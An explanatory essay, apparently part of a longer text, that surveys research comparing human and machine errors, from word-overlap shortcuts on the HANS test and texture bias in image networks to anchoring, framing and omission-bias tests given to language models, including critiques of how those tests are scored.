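Language models can take shortcuts too. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true if the premise is. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were relying on word overlap between the two sentences. They identified three heuristics that would work well on MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs.

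| Heuristic | What it takes a premise to imply | A case where it fails | Training pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

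Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. All three are right in about 90% or more of the training pairs where they apply, so a model has little to gain by learning anything better.

McCoy and colleagues wrote a test called HANS to tell the heuristics apart from real inference. It has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. Every pair fits one of the heuristics, but the hypothesis follows from the premise in half of them. A model that uses the heuristics gets that half right and the other half wrong.

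Four models trained on MNLI came close to doing this. The best was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which scored 84% on ordinary MNLI questions. On HANS, it was right at least 95% of the time for each heuristic when the hypothesis followed from the premise. When it didn't follow, BERT was right on 16% of lexical overlap cases, 4% of subsequence cases and 16% of constituent cases. The other three models scored between 1% and 11% on those cases. BERT always treated a sentence like "The doctor saw the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer saw the doctor", even though other tests suggest that it can distinguish subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data, which did little to train the models to use distinctions they could represent. Models retrained with HANS-like examples did far better.

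BERT's 84% illustrates why Geirhos and colleagues recommend adapting Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology, to machine learning. Under their version, researchers shouldn't credit a system with a sophisticated ability if a shortcut would explain its results equally well.

People found HANS hard too, but their errors had a different pattern. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 92% for Mechanical Turk workers on MNLI in another study. They were right 75% of the time when the hypothesis followed and 77% when it didn't. If they had relied on overlap, the first figure would have been much higher than the second. Three linguists averaged 97%. McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of the 200 crowd workers for missing at least one of ten easy control questions, so the crowd figures are for fairly careful readers.

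People sometimes make the subsequence error. In an earlier psychology experiment that McCoy and colleagues describe, participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some said that Jerry had played the violin. The networks' errors therefore match people's on some kinds of sentence, but not across the whole test.

Later models vary a lot. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave HANS questions to eight language models that were current in 2023 and early 2024, without training them on the task. The table shows scores averaged over the three heuristics, and the last column is the first score minus the second. The overlap heuristics would produce a large positive number there.

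| Who answered | Right when the hypothesis follows | Right when it doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 75% | 77% | −2 |
| BERT (2019 test) | 97% | 12% | +85 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 98% | 16% | +82 |
| Gemini Pro | 83% | 65% | +18 |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 85% | +12 |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 82% | −28 |

GPT-4 was close to perfect on the lexical overlap cases but still missed about a quarter of the subsequence cases where the hypothesis didn't follow. Mistral 7B made the opposite error, often rejecting conclusions that did follow, so by 2024 it was already too broad to claim that language models rely on word overlap. The error also depended on the prompt. When Yuan and colleagues put three worked examples before the question, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat's score on cases where the hypothesis didn't follow fell from between 35% and 54% to under 4%. We wouldn't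 expect such a change if the model were applying a fixed heuristic.

Overall accuracy can hide a model's use of shortcuts. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), Min, Yang and Wein found that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, got 82% on HANS. Adding a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning raised this to 87%, apparently because the diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences and pushed the model towards answering "doesn't follow". On MNLI, adding the diagrams cut accuracy from 91% to 75%.

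Small models still fail the test. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a BERT model trained in the ordinary way was right on only 9.5% of the lexical overlap cases in which the conclusion doesn't follow. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% overall, barely better than giving the same answer every time. None of these studies tested the strongest models now available.

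### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known direct comparison of people and networks used pictures with conflicting cues. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a program that repaints one image in the style of another to create, for example, a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from 16 object categories. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing, and then picked a category. The researchers gave the same images to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

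The usual score is shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The score counts only answers that matched one of the two cues. Among those answers, people nearly always chose the shape, such as the cat, while the networks usually chose the other cue, such as the elephant. Both people and networks also gave a substantial number of answers that matched neither cue, so 95.9% doesn't mean that people recognised nearly every shape.

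Convolutional networks can learn to use shape as well as texture. ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81% when Geirhos and colleagues trained it on images whose textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings. On ordinary photographs, though, texture was apparently enough. Networks limited to small patches of an image also did well on ImageNet.

Models that combine vision with language come closer than image-only models to people's reliance on shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of vision-language models from 2023 and early 2024. When the models had to choose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Many of them get their visual input from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, which scores about 60% on its own. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision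 Training* (2026) found that standard image networks still relied mostly on texture, and that training with guidance from language shifted them towards shape.

The exact percentages are hard to interpret because the two cues are hard to separate. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that some of the "textures" contain outlines from the objects they came from. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues often used a picture of many copies of the object as the texture, so a network that answers "bottle" when it sees a car covered in little bottles may be recognising the shape of a bottle. This probably doesn't account for the whole gap between 96% and 22%.

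### Seven other conflicts

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, extended the method to seven other pairs or sets of cues and tested vision-language models from 2025 and 2026. In one test, two pictures appeared side by side. In another, a printed word contradicted the object behind it. A third combined a blurred version of one picture with the fine detail of another. Over 54,000 people answered the same questions online. The table shows how often people and three of the models chose the cue named in the first column.

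| Cue chosen | People | Gemma 4 12B | InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left picture, not right | 51% | 72% | 47% | 53% |
| Top picture, not bottom | 51% | 69% | 35% | 62% |
| Foreground, not background | 60% | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Green channel, not red or blue | 71% | 58% | 55% | 47% |
| Coarse content, not fine detail | 80% | 44% | 60% | 56% |
| Phase, not amplitude | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
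| Object, not printed word | 68% | 93% | 57% | 88% |

The phase test mathematically splits each image into phase, which records where the light and dark patterns lie, and amplitude, which records how strong they are.

Qwen3.5 9B leaned the same way as people on all seven tests, but this is not strong evidence of a shared bias. People were nearly even on left against right and top against bottom, so agreement there means very little. In the foreground against background test, the foreground picture partly covers the other, so any observer would probably recognise it more often. Coarse against fine is a better test because people leaned heavily one way, at 80%. No model came near that figure, and the Gemma models leaned the other way.

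Even the human figure of 80% needs some care, because it may partly reflect how large the images appeared on the participants' own screens. Fine detail disappears when a picture is small or far away, so the part of such an image a person sees depends on how large it looks, whereas a model has no viewing distance in that sense.

The models also showed no common pattern. Some chose the left picture more often and others the right, and models of different sizes from the same family sometimes differed. This makes it difficult to describe any one result as a bias of AI in general.

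### Cues that people miss

In all these experiments, people could at least see both cues. Gaurav Malhotra, Marin Dujmović and Jeffrey Bowers asked in *Feature blindness* (2022) what happens when people have to learn which cues matter. They invented new categories of object so that nobody could know in advance what defined them. Each object's shape helped to predict its category, but so did a second feature, such as a small patch in a particular place. The second feature was sometimes the better predictor.

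People mostly learned the shape and overlooked the non-shape feature, even when it was more reliable. If two features were useful, they tended to learn only one. When the researchers removed shape and other global features, people often failed to learn the categories at all. Convolutional networks, by contrast, relied on the non-shape features, and more heavily as those features became more predictive.

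In this task, the networks made better use of the available evidence and people had the stronger bias. The people took the shortcut if both are judged by statistical optimality, the standard Hermann and colleagues use. Outside the laboratory, though, shape is a good guide to most objects and a small patch usually isn't.

Malhotra and colleagues also tested networks first trained to have a shape bias. These networks still picked up the non-shape features in the new task. So although they had shown a shape bias similar to people's on earlier images, they didn't learn in a similar way. The researchers conclude that the human bias comes largely from constraints that people bring to the task, while a network's bias follows the statistics of whatever it is currently learning.

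Networks can even use cues that people can hardly see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and file compression leave in an image. These traces can predict what is in a photograph because, for example, pictures of football tend to be taken with longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test whether networks exploit such links, the researchers assigned a compression setting to each ImageNet category and varied how often images in that category used it. The more consistent the link, the more the compression settings interfered with how the network recognized objects. When the link was strong, the network also did worse on ordinary images. People couldn't make this error in the same way, because the cue is largely invisible to them.

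### Do people and networks fail on the same images?

Two observers can have the same accuracy, or even the same shape bias, and still go wrong on entirely different images. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a way to check this in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). Their measure, error consistency, uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

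Here two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each is right on 80% of the images. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Out of 100 images, each observer gets 20 wrong, and they share 12 of those errors instead of the 4 expected by chance. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

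When Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied this to object recognition, people were fairly consistent with one another, and convolutional networks were remarkably consistent with one another, even when their architectures differed. But consistency between people and networks was only slightly above chance, so the errors networks shared were mostly different from the errors people shared.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), by Geirhos and others, compared 90 people with a much wider range of models on distorted and unusual images. The best models now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the tests, but they still made different errors. Training on much more data often brought their errors closer to people's. In 2023, Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Geirhos reported that classifiers built from image generators matched human errors more closely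 than any earlier model. When Gavrikov and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024, these classifiers were the only models known to have a human-level shape bias.

In 2024, Gavrikov and colleagues compared each vision-language model with its own image encoder, the part that turns the picture into numbers, and found values of κ between 0.51 and 0.79. Adding a language model therefore changed which images the system got wrong, but a large share of the errors stayed the same. For the vision-language models tested in 2026, human answers are available on the seven cue conflicts, but the published comparison is between overall preferences, which can match even if the errors don't.

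A low κ can also be misleading. If one observer is right 95% of the time and another 60%, they can agree on at most 65% of images, and they would agree on 59% by chance. The largest possible κ is therefore about 0.15, even if the weaker observer also gets wrong every image that the better one does. κ also doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person calls a blurry cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, they count as agreeing. κ works best on images where both observers have similar accuracy and make many errors.

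### How far the comparison can go

The modest version of the analogy, that people and machines both make systematic errors, requires a correct answer to judge them against, and not all of these experiments have one. HANS does, because each premise either implies its hypothesis or doesn't. The image of a cat with elephant skin has no correct label, and Geirhos and colleagues told their participants so. Naming the texture is an error only when the texture is misleading about a real object. Hermann and colleagues suggest the example of a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin might look to a network more like an elephant's.

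Cue-conflict experiments can test the stronger claim that people and machines err in the same direction on the same problems. That claim has mostly failed for image networks trained only on labelled photographs and for the language models of 2019. For later models, the result depends on the cue and the model, and a few of the matches are weak enough to be coincidence. Agreement on individual images would be better evidence than agreement in the totals, but fewer studies have measured it.

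The implications of these experiments outside the laboratory are less certain. A picture with the outline of one animal and the skin of another is unlike any normal photograph, and a network's answer to it may not predict how the network classifies ordinary pictures. The HANS sentences come from templates and are sometimes so awkward that people misread them. Artificial stimuli let researchers separate cues that usually occur together, but researchers cannot tell from the results alone how often those cues occur separately in practice.

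Prior learning also complicates comparisons between people and networks. An adult who sorts drawings by shape has spent decades naming solid objects, while the networks in WCST-ML had seen only the drawings. A difference between them could come from how they learn or from what they had already learned. Invented categories reduce this problem, and Malhotra and colleagues reduced it further by giving their networks a shape bias in advance. But experimenters cannot remove what an adult has already learned, so even the best of these experiments compare people with networks that have much narrower experience.

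## Psychological tests given to language models

Language models learn from much more than drawings and photographs, and they can answer the same written questions that psychologists ask people, which makes it fairer to compare them with people.

### The same question twice

A typical test asks a model to make a decision, then asks again in a separate conversation with one change that shouldn't matter. The first version is the control and the second is the treatment. As in the wheel of fortune experiment, a consistent difference between the answers counts as a bias even when the right answer is unknown or, as with many management decisions, doesn't exist.

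*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests for anchoring with pairs of prompts, a control version and a treatment version. In one pair, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. It picks one of 11 options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Only the treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

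Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores such pairs with this formula:

s = k(μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_T and μ_C are the average option numbers chosen in the treatment and the control, and n is the number of options. The direction k is +1 if the human bias would raise the option number and −1 if it would lower it.

Suppose a model answers each version ten times, and its average answer is option 4 (30%) in the control and option 6 (50%) in the treatment. People would also move up towards the anchor of 87%, so k is +1 and the score is (6 − 4)/10 = +0.2. A move down to option 3 would have scored −0.1. With an anchor of 5%, people would move down, so k would be −1 and the same move to option 3 would score +0.1. Dividing by n − 1 keeps every score between −1 and +1, however many options the question has.

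The sign of a score matters because random answers also differ from each other. Malberg and colleagues included a dummy model that picked options at random, and its signed scores averaged about zero. When the signs were ignored, its average was 0.54, well above the range of 0.32 to 0.41 for the 20 real models. Ignoring the sign therefore makes noise look like bias, especially when a score comes from a single pair of answers.

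### Early results

In one of the first such studies, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave classic vignettes (short written scenarios) to OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. It handled many of them as well as people do and made several human-like errors. But small changes to the vignettes could make its answers much worse, which suggests that some of its similarity to people depended on familiar wording.

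Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski (2023) gave language models questions with a tempting wrong answer, in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best-known such question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Among OpenAI's earlier models, larger ones gave the tempting answer more often, perhaps because a model has to follow a question fairly well to be misled by it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided the error. They often wrote out their working, but stayed accurate even when the researchers prevented this.

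Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2022) tested language models on logical reasoning. People are more likely to accept an argument as valid when they believe its conclusion. For example, "all flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" can seem valid, but the same argument is clearly invalid with cows in place of roses. The language models showed a similar effect and reasoned more accurately when the content of a problem supported the logic.

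Other early comparisons gave mixed results. According to a survey, *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-3.5 resembled people on anchoring and several other tests. Another study in the survey found that models gave irrational answers to mathematical questions, but their errors differed from people's. A third found that popular models generally didn't reproduce the way people's answers to opinion surveys shift with the wording, especially after training on human feedback.

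### Two large batteries

Early studies mostly covered a few biases in a few models. Malberg and colleagues wrote templates for 30 biases that matter in management, and had GPT-4o fill in the details for 200 scenarios. They made five variants for each combination of bias and scenario, and gave the resulting 30,000 tests to 20 models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

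Every bias appeared in at least some of the models, and most of the average scores were in the human direction. Anchoring averaged +0.39, although individual models ranged from −0.05 to +0.67. Framing, tested by describing the same percentage either positively or negatively, averaged +0.41. Two biases were strongly reversed. People tend to stick with the status quo, but the models leaned towards change. People also tend to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, whereas the models leaned towards selling those that had lost value.

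This is fairly good evidence that people and models err in the same direction, at least for models of that generation. It shows little about whether they err by the same amount, because Malberg and colleagues took the direction of human errors from earlier literature and didn't give their 30,000 tests to people.

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested more models on fewer biases. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases, made 25 variants of each, and wrote every variant at five levels of detail. They collected over 2.8 million answers from 45 models, mostly released in 2024 and 2025. The share of answers that fitted a bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table shows four of the models.

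| Share of biased answers | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 28% | 21% | 21% | 44% |
| Framing | 6% | 19% | 26% | 70% |
| Confirmation | 3% | 1% | 14% | 60% |
| Representativeness | 28% | 47% | 45% | 57% |
| All eight biases | 18% | 18% | 26% | 57% |

Larger models generally did better, up to a point. In the Qwen2.5 family, the overall figure fell from 57% with 0.5 billion parameters to 39% with 7 billion and 31% with both 32 billion and 72 billion. But Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how biased it was.

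The disagreement may arise partly because Knipper and colleagues counted biased answers without asking a control question. In one of their examples, a question mentions that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year, then asks how many people live in Florida. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as anchored, since the true figure is over 20 million. But a small model may not know Florida's population. Asking the same question without the traffic figure would distinguish anchoring from ignorance. Similarly, when one of three options counts as biased, a model that guesses at random will look biased a third of the time. The 17.8% and 57.3% are therefore better read as error rates on questions that invite a biased answer than as measures of how much an irrelevant detail changed the answers.

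### Doing nothing in moral dilemmas

People tend to judge a harmful action as worse than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared this bias in people and language models in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Their first study used a representative sample of 285 Americans. On dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

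In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models tended to answer "no", a bias that people didn't share. The models' advice could therefore flip when the question changed from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it. This also matters for the first result, because "no" usually means inaction.

Asking each question both ways separates omission bias from a preference for answering "no". Suppose a model recommends inaction 90% of the time when "no" means inaction, but 50% of the time when "yes" does. The average is 70%, so the model favours inaction by 20 points over an even split. Its preference for "no" adds another 20 points under the first wording. A study that used only that wording would report an omission bias of 40 points, twice the real size.

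*OMIT the Action* (2026) agrees that Cheung's team found a stronger omission bias in models than in people, but notes that the result rests on 13 paired vignettes and a few model families. The vignettes also came from studies of people, with no stated procedure for choosing ones likely to produce the bias in a model. Whether a preference for inaction is an error is also disputed, because many people think that causing harm really is worse than allowing it. They should still object to a model that changes its advice when the wording changes from "do it" to "refrain from it".

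### More reasoning, similar bias

Many recent models write out intermediate text before they answer. These reasoning models do much better on mathematics and programming, so they might also be less biased. Psychologists often attribute biases such as anchoring to fast, intuitive judgement that slower thinking can correct. If a model's reasoning works like slow thinking, its biases should shrink as the reasoning gets longer.

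Kraishan tested this prediction in October 2026 with 30 of Malberg's vignettes, five for each of six biases. The seven models came from four families:

- Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning
- GPT-5.1, which served as its own comparison with reasoning switched off
- DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3
- the reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3

Kraishan asked for either no reasoning or up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of it (a token is a word or part of one). Each model answered every version of every vignette ten times at each setting it could use, for a total of 12,350 calls.

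The token limits did not work as intended. Claude averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three higher limits, far below the larger ones. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit, even though the highest was eight times the 1,024-token one. The DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared biases with the number of tokens the models actually used.

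Ignoring the direction of the bias, the reasoning models scored 0.031 higher on average than their comparison models, which scored about 0.25. The increase isn't reliable, but its 95% confidence interval, from −0.010 to +0.074, includes only tiny decreases. No model's bias reliably fell as the model used more tokens.

Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction. It appeared in all seven models, with a mean of +0.163, or about 16 percentage points on the 0% to 100% scale. The last column of the table gives GPT-4o's scores from Malberg's earlier study.

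| Bias | Kraishan's seven models | 95% interval | GPT-4o in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | +0.60 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | +0.48 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | +0.62 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | 0.00 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | +0.12 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | +0.13 |

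Only anchoring and framing differed reliably from zero once Kraishan tested the averages of the five vignettes and corrected for running six tests.

Kraishan also added an instruction to the anchoring questions to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered anchoring on all five vignettes, but only by 0.015 on average, or about 1.5 of the 16 percentage points. The result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), and anchoring increased in DeepSeek-V3.

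The study used only five vignettes per bias, and asking ten times about one marketing budget gives little evidence about other decisions. The reasoning was also short, and Kraishan draws no conclusions about reasoning longer than roughly 3,400 tokens. Claude Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and neither this study nor the two large batteries include the strongest models of late 2026. Longer reasoning in a stronger model could well give a different result.

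Even so, the anchoring result is relevant to whether people and models err for the same reason. In Lieder's account of human anchoring, extra steps of adjustment should reduce the anchor's effect. If reasoning tokens are similar to those steps, they should have reduced anchoring, but they did not.

Knipper and colleagues found that reasoning reduced bias, but almost entirely on framing questions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 gave the biased answer to these questions 14% of the time, compared with 40% for the ordinary Qwen2.5 of that size. On anchoring questions the rates were nearly equal, at 27% and 28%. This may be because reasoning helps more when a question can be settled by calculation. One of the framing questions asks the reader to choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Subtracting 11 from 100 shows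 that the first surgeon is better, but no calculation gives the right answer to an anchoring question about the budget for a social media campaign.

### Did framing really reverse?

Malberg's models were susceptible to framing in the human direction, and Kraishan's apparently in the opposite one. Kraishan suggests that the difference could come from newer models, from averaging over ten answers instead of scoring one, or from the small number of vignettes. Heavy training on human preferences might have pushed the newer models past neutrality. There is also a more mundane possibility. In its most common form, Malberg's score is

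m = k(a_C − a_T) / max(a_C, a_T)

where a_C and a_T are the answers to the control and the treatment. This subtracts the treatment from the control, and Kraishan's formula does the reverse. Kraishan took the value of k for each vignette from Malberg's data and describes applying it as specified, so that positive scores always mean the human direction. But if nobody changed the sign of k to suit the new formula, an ordinary framing effect would come out negative.

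Suppose a model follows the human pattern and rates a product 6 out of 7 when told that 90% of customers are satisfied, but 4 out of 7 when told that 10% are dissatisfied. With k = 1, Malberg's formula gives (6 − 4)/6 = +0.33, while Kraishan's gives (4 − 6)/6 = −0.33.

This problem may not affect anchoring. The general version of Malberg's formula compares how far each answer lies from a reference point. If the anchor is the reference point and is higher than both answers, the control answer's distance minus the treatment answer's distance equals the treatment answer minus the control answer. In that case, Kraishan's formula would give the right sign for anchoring and the wrong sign for the rest.

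The results fit this explanation rather well. Flipping the signs of the five negative scores would make loss aversion the largest at +0.586 and framing next at +0.336, with the other three small. GPT-4o's two highest scores among the same five biases are also for loss aversion and framing, in that order. A real reversal of framing would also be odd, because models would have to rate a product more highly when they are told about its failures.

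None of this proves a sign error, but Kraishan released the code and data, so someone could check. Until then, it seems unwise to conclude that newer models have reversed the human framing effect. A sign error wouldn't change the main findings about reasoning, because they concern only the size of the scores. It would change a secondary finding. Kraishan reports that the signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 drifted further from the human direction with more reasoning, but if the sign is wrong, most of that drift was towards the human direction.

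The sizes of the anchoring effect in the two studies are also hard to compare because the formulas differ. Malberg's usual formula gives 0.67 for a move from option 1 to option 3, but 0.2 for a move from option 8 to option 10. With 11 options, Kraishan's formula gives 0.2 for both. So the fall from +0.39 to +0.163 doesn't show that newer models anchor less.

### Longer reasoning about unstereotypical pairs

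Reasoning length can be a measure of bias as well as a possible remedy for it. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words or images into categories as fast as they can. In one round, White people and good things go on one side of the screen, and Black people and bad things go on the other. In the next round the pairing switches, and people on average get slower. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) describes a similar test for reasoning models that counts reasoning steps instead of seconds. Messi Lee and Lai used OpenAI's o3-mini in an early version from 2025.

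The models reasoned for longer when the material went against a stereotype than when it fitted one. A model could show this pattern even if it sorted every word correctly, so the pattern is a different sort of evidence from a biased answer. Lai regards it as a way to see what happens before the output.

The parallel calls for caution for two reasons. First, psychologists disagree about what the human test measures. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption...*, reports on an analysis of 109,000 sessions, which suggests that scores have more to do with conscious efforts to avoid mistakes than with automatic prejudice. Second, a token count isn't a reaction time. Biswas (2025), in *Position*, argues that researchers shouldn't treat a model's intermediate text as a record of human-like thinking. A model might write more about an unstereotypical pairing because the pairing is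 harder for it to apply, or because safety training makes it comment on stereotypes. Reading the text might help distinguish these explanations, but it can mislead, since the reasons a model writes down aren't always the ones that determined its answer.

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether reasoning reduces stereotyped answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found reductions of up to 91% in some settings, although the effect varied across models and topics. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) found stereotyped associations in all ten models they tested, and reasoning did not significantly weaken these associations.

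The first of these papers offers a possible explanation for some of the variation. In people, tests of automatic associations tend to reflect the surrounding culture, while direct questions reveal their conscious beliefs. Reasoning may similarly shift a model from the associations in its training text to the answers it would give if asked directly. That would reduce bias on race or gender, where developers have trained models to give egalitarian answers, but do little for an anchoring question about a marketing budget. Consistent with this, reasoning affected social associations differently from those with no social content.

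### When the change isn't irrelevant

A paired test works only if a sensible person would give the same answer to both versions. Malberg and colleagues reviewed their designs among themselves until they all agreed that each was valid, but several still look doubtful.

In the test for risk compensation, the treatment adds that a new regulation has reduced the danger of a risky option. Someone who then becomes more willing to take the risk is responding to relevant information. The bandwagon test includes information about which of two opinions most colleagues hold, and colleagues' opinions are often informative. The availability test includes a recent case of the outcome in question, which is at least weak evidence.

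Information bias, the habit of asking for facts that couldn't change a decision, had the highest average in the battery, at +0.54. The model says how confident it is about going ahead with a plan in the control, and whether it needs more information first in the treatment. Because these are different questions, a careful manager who was fairly confident about a plan but still wanted to know more would score as biased.

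The loss aversion test has a different problem. It measures a stable preference, not a response to an irrelevant change. The test offers a choice between a sure gain of a and a gamble with an even chance of winning λa or losing a. The two versions swap the order of the options, and a model scores as loss averse if it consistently picks the sure gain. A model that ignored the order and always took the gamble would get the most extreme negative score, though Kraishan writes, of the tests in general, that a large score in either direction means sensitivity to something irrelevant. There is no obvious reason why more reasoning would lead a model to abandon such a preference.

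The preference may not even be a mistake. Malberg and colleagues describe the gamble as the more profitable option on average, and require only that λ be greater than 2. The gamble's average payoff is

½ × λa − ½ × a = (λ − 1)a/2

which is greater than the sure gain only if λ is greater than 3. If λ is 2.5, the gamble is worth 0.75a on average, so a model that picks the sure gain is choosing the better option and scoring as biased for it.

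Knipper and colleagues' scenarios raise similar doubts. In one, you meet an electrician and a therapist, and one of them is wearing overalls and boots. Saying that the other is the therapist counts as representativeness bias. But electricians wear overalls much more often than therapists do, so the clothes are good evidence. Tversky and Kahneman's test with engineers and lawyers was fairer, because they told participants how many of each there were and participants ignored the numbers.

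Anchoring is stronger evidence of error, but it isn't conclusive. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects could see that the number came from a wheel of fortune, so they had no reason to treat it as informative. But a manager who is asked "do you intend to allocate more than 87%?" might reasonably suppose that the number was chosen for a reason. For a model trained on conversations in which questions usually have a point, using the number may be similarly reasonable.

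Even framing, the textbook case of equivalent descriptions, depends on how people understand the words. In the standard experiment, the same programme is described either as saving 200 of 600 people or as leaving 400 to die. Mandel (2014) found that many people took "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, and that the framing effect disappeared when the question said "exactly". Model tests rarely check for this. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) comes close by giving five models several stories with the same odds, then the bare mathematics. If answers vary across the stories, the language is causing the difference, since the odds are the same.

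### Wording and memory

The result of even a sound test can depend on its exact wording. When Knipper and colleagues added detail to their prompts, the share of answers showing availability bias fell from 28% at the lowest level of detail to 13% at the highest. Over the same range, overattribution, which means blaming a person's character for something the situation might explain, rose from 33% to 46%. A researcher who used only the lowest level would have found the two biases almost equally common, and missed that overattribution was more than three times as common as availability bias at the highest.

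The test may also have appeared in a model's training data. Binz and Schulz used classic vignettes, and textbooks explain the answers to many of them. *CogBias* (2026) draws partly on sunk-cost scenarios published in 1985. Training on explanations of the correct answer can make a model look unbiased, while training on many accounts of how people typically respond can lead it to reproduce those responses.

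New scenarios reduce this problem only until models are trained on them. Malberg's dataset has been public since October 2024, and although the researchers asked people not to train models on it, the newer models Kraishan tested could have encountered it. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025) uses a benchmark designed to keep changing, which expands 16 realistic software engineering tasks, each with a biased and an unbiased version, into new ones. A model is less likely to have memorised a particular question from this benchmark, but it can still recognise a familiar kind of question in a new setting, such as the bat and ball problem rewritten to be about a laptop and a mouse.

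## Training experiments on where language models' biases come from

Testing a finished model can show that its errors resemble people's, but not how they arose. To find that out, researchers compare a model before and after a stage of training, swap its training data, or trace what happens inside it while it answers.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words in a large amount of text. In finetuning, which is much shorter, developers shape how it responds, using examples of instructions with good answers (instruction tuning) or people's judgements of which answers are better (preference finetuning).

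A language model could pick up humanlike errors such as anchoring by learning to imitate human text, since people's biases appear throughout what they write, as *CogBias* points out. The errors could also come from finetuning, if the people who write the examples or judge the answers favour biased ones. Or the model's own computation could produce them, even if the training text contained none.

The error has the same kind of cause as in humans only if the computational explanation is right, because Tversky and Kahneman's subjects weren't repeating other people's guesses about the United Nations.

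### Before and after finetuning

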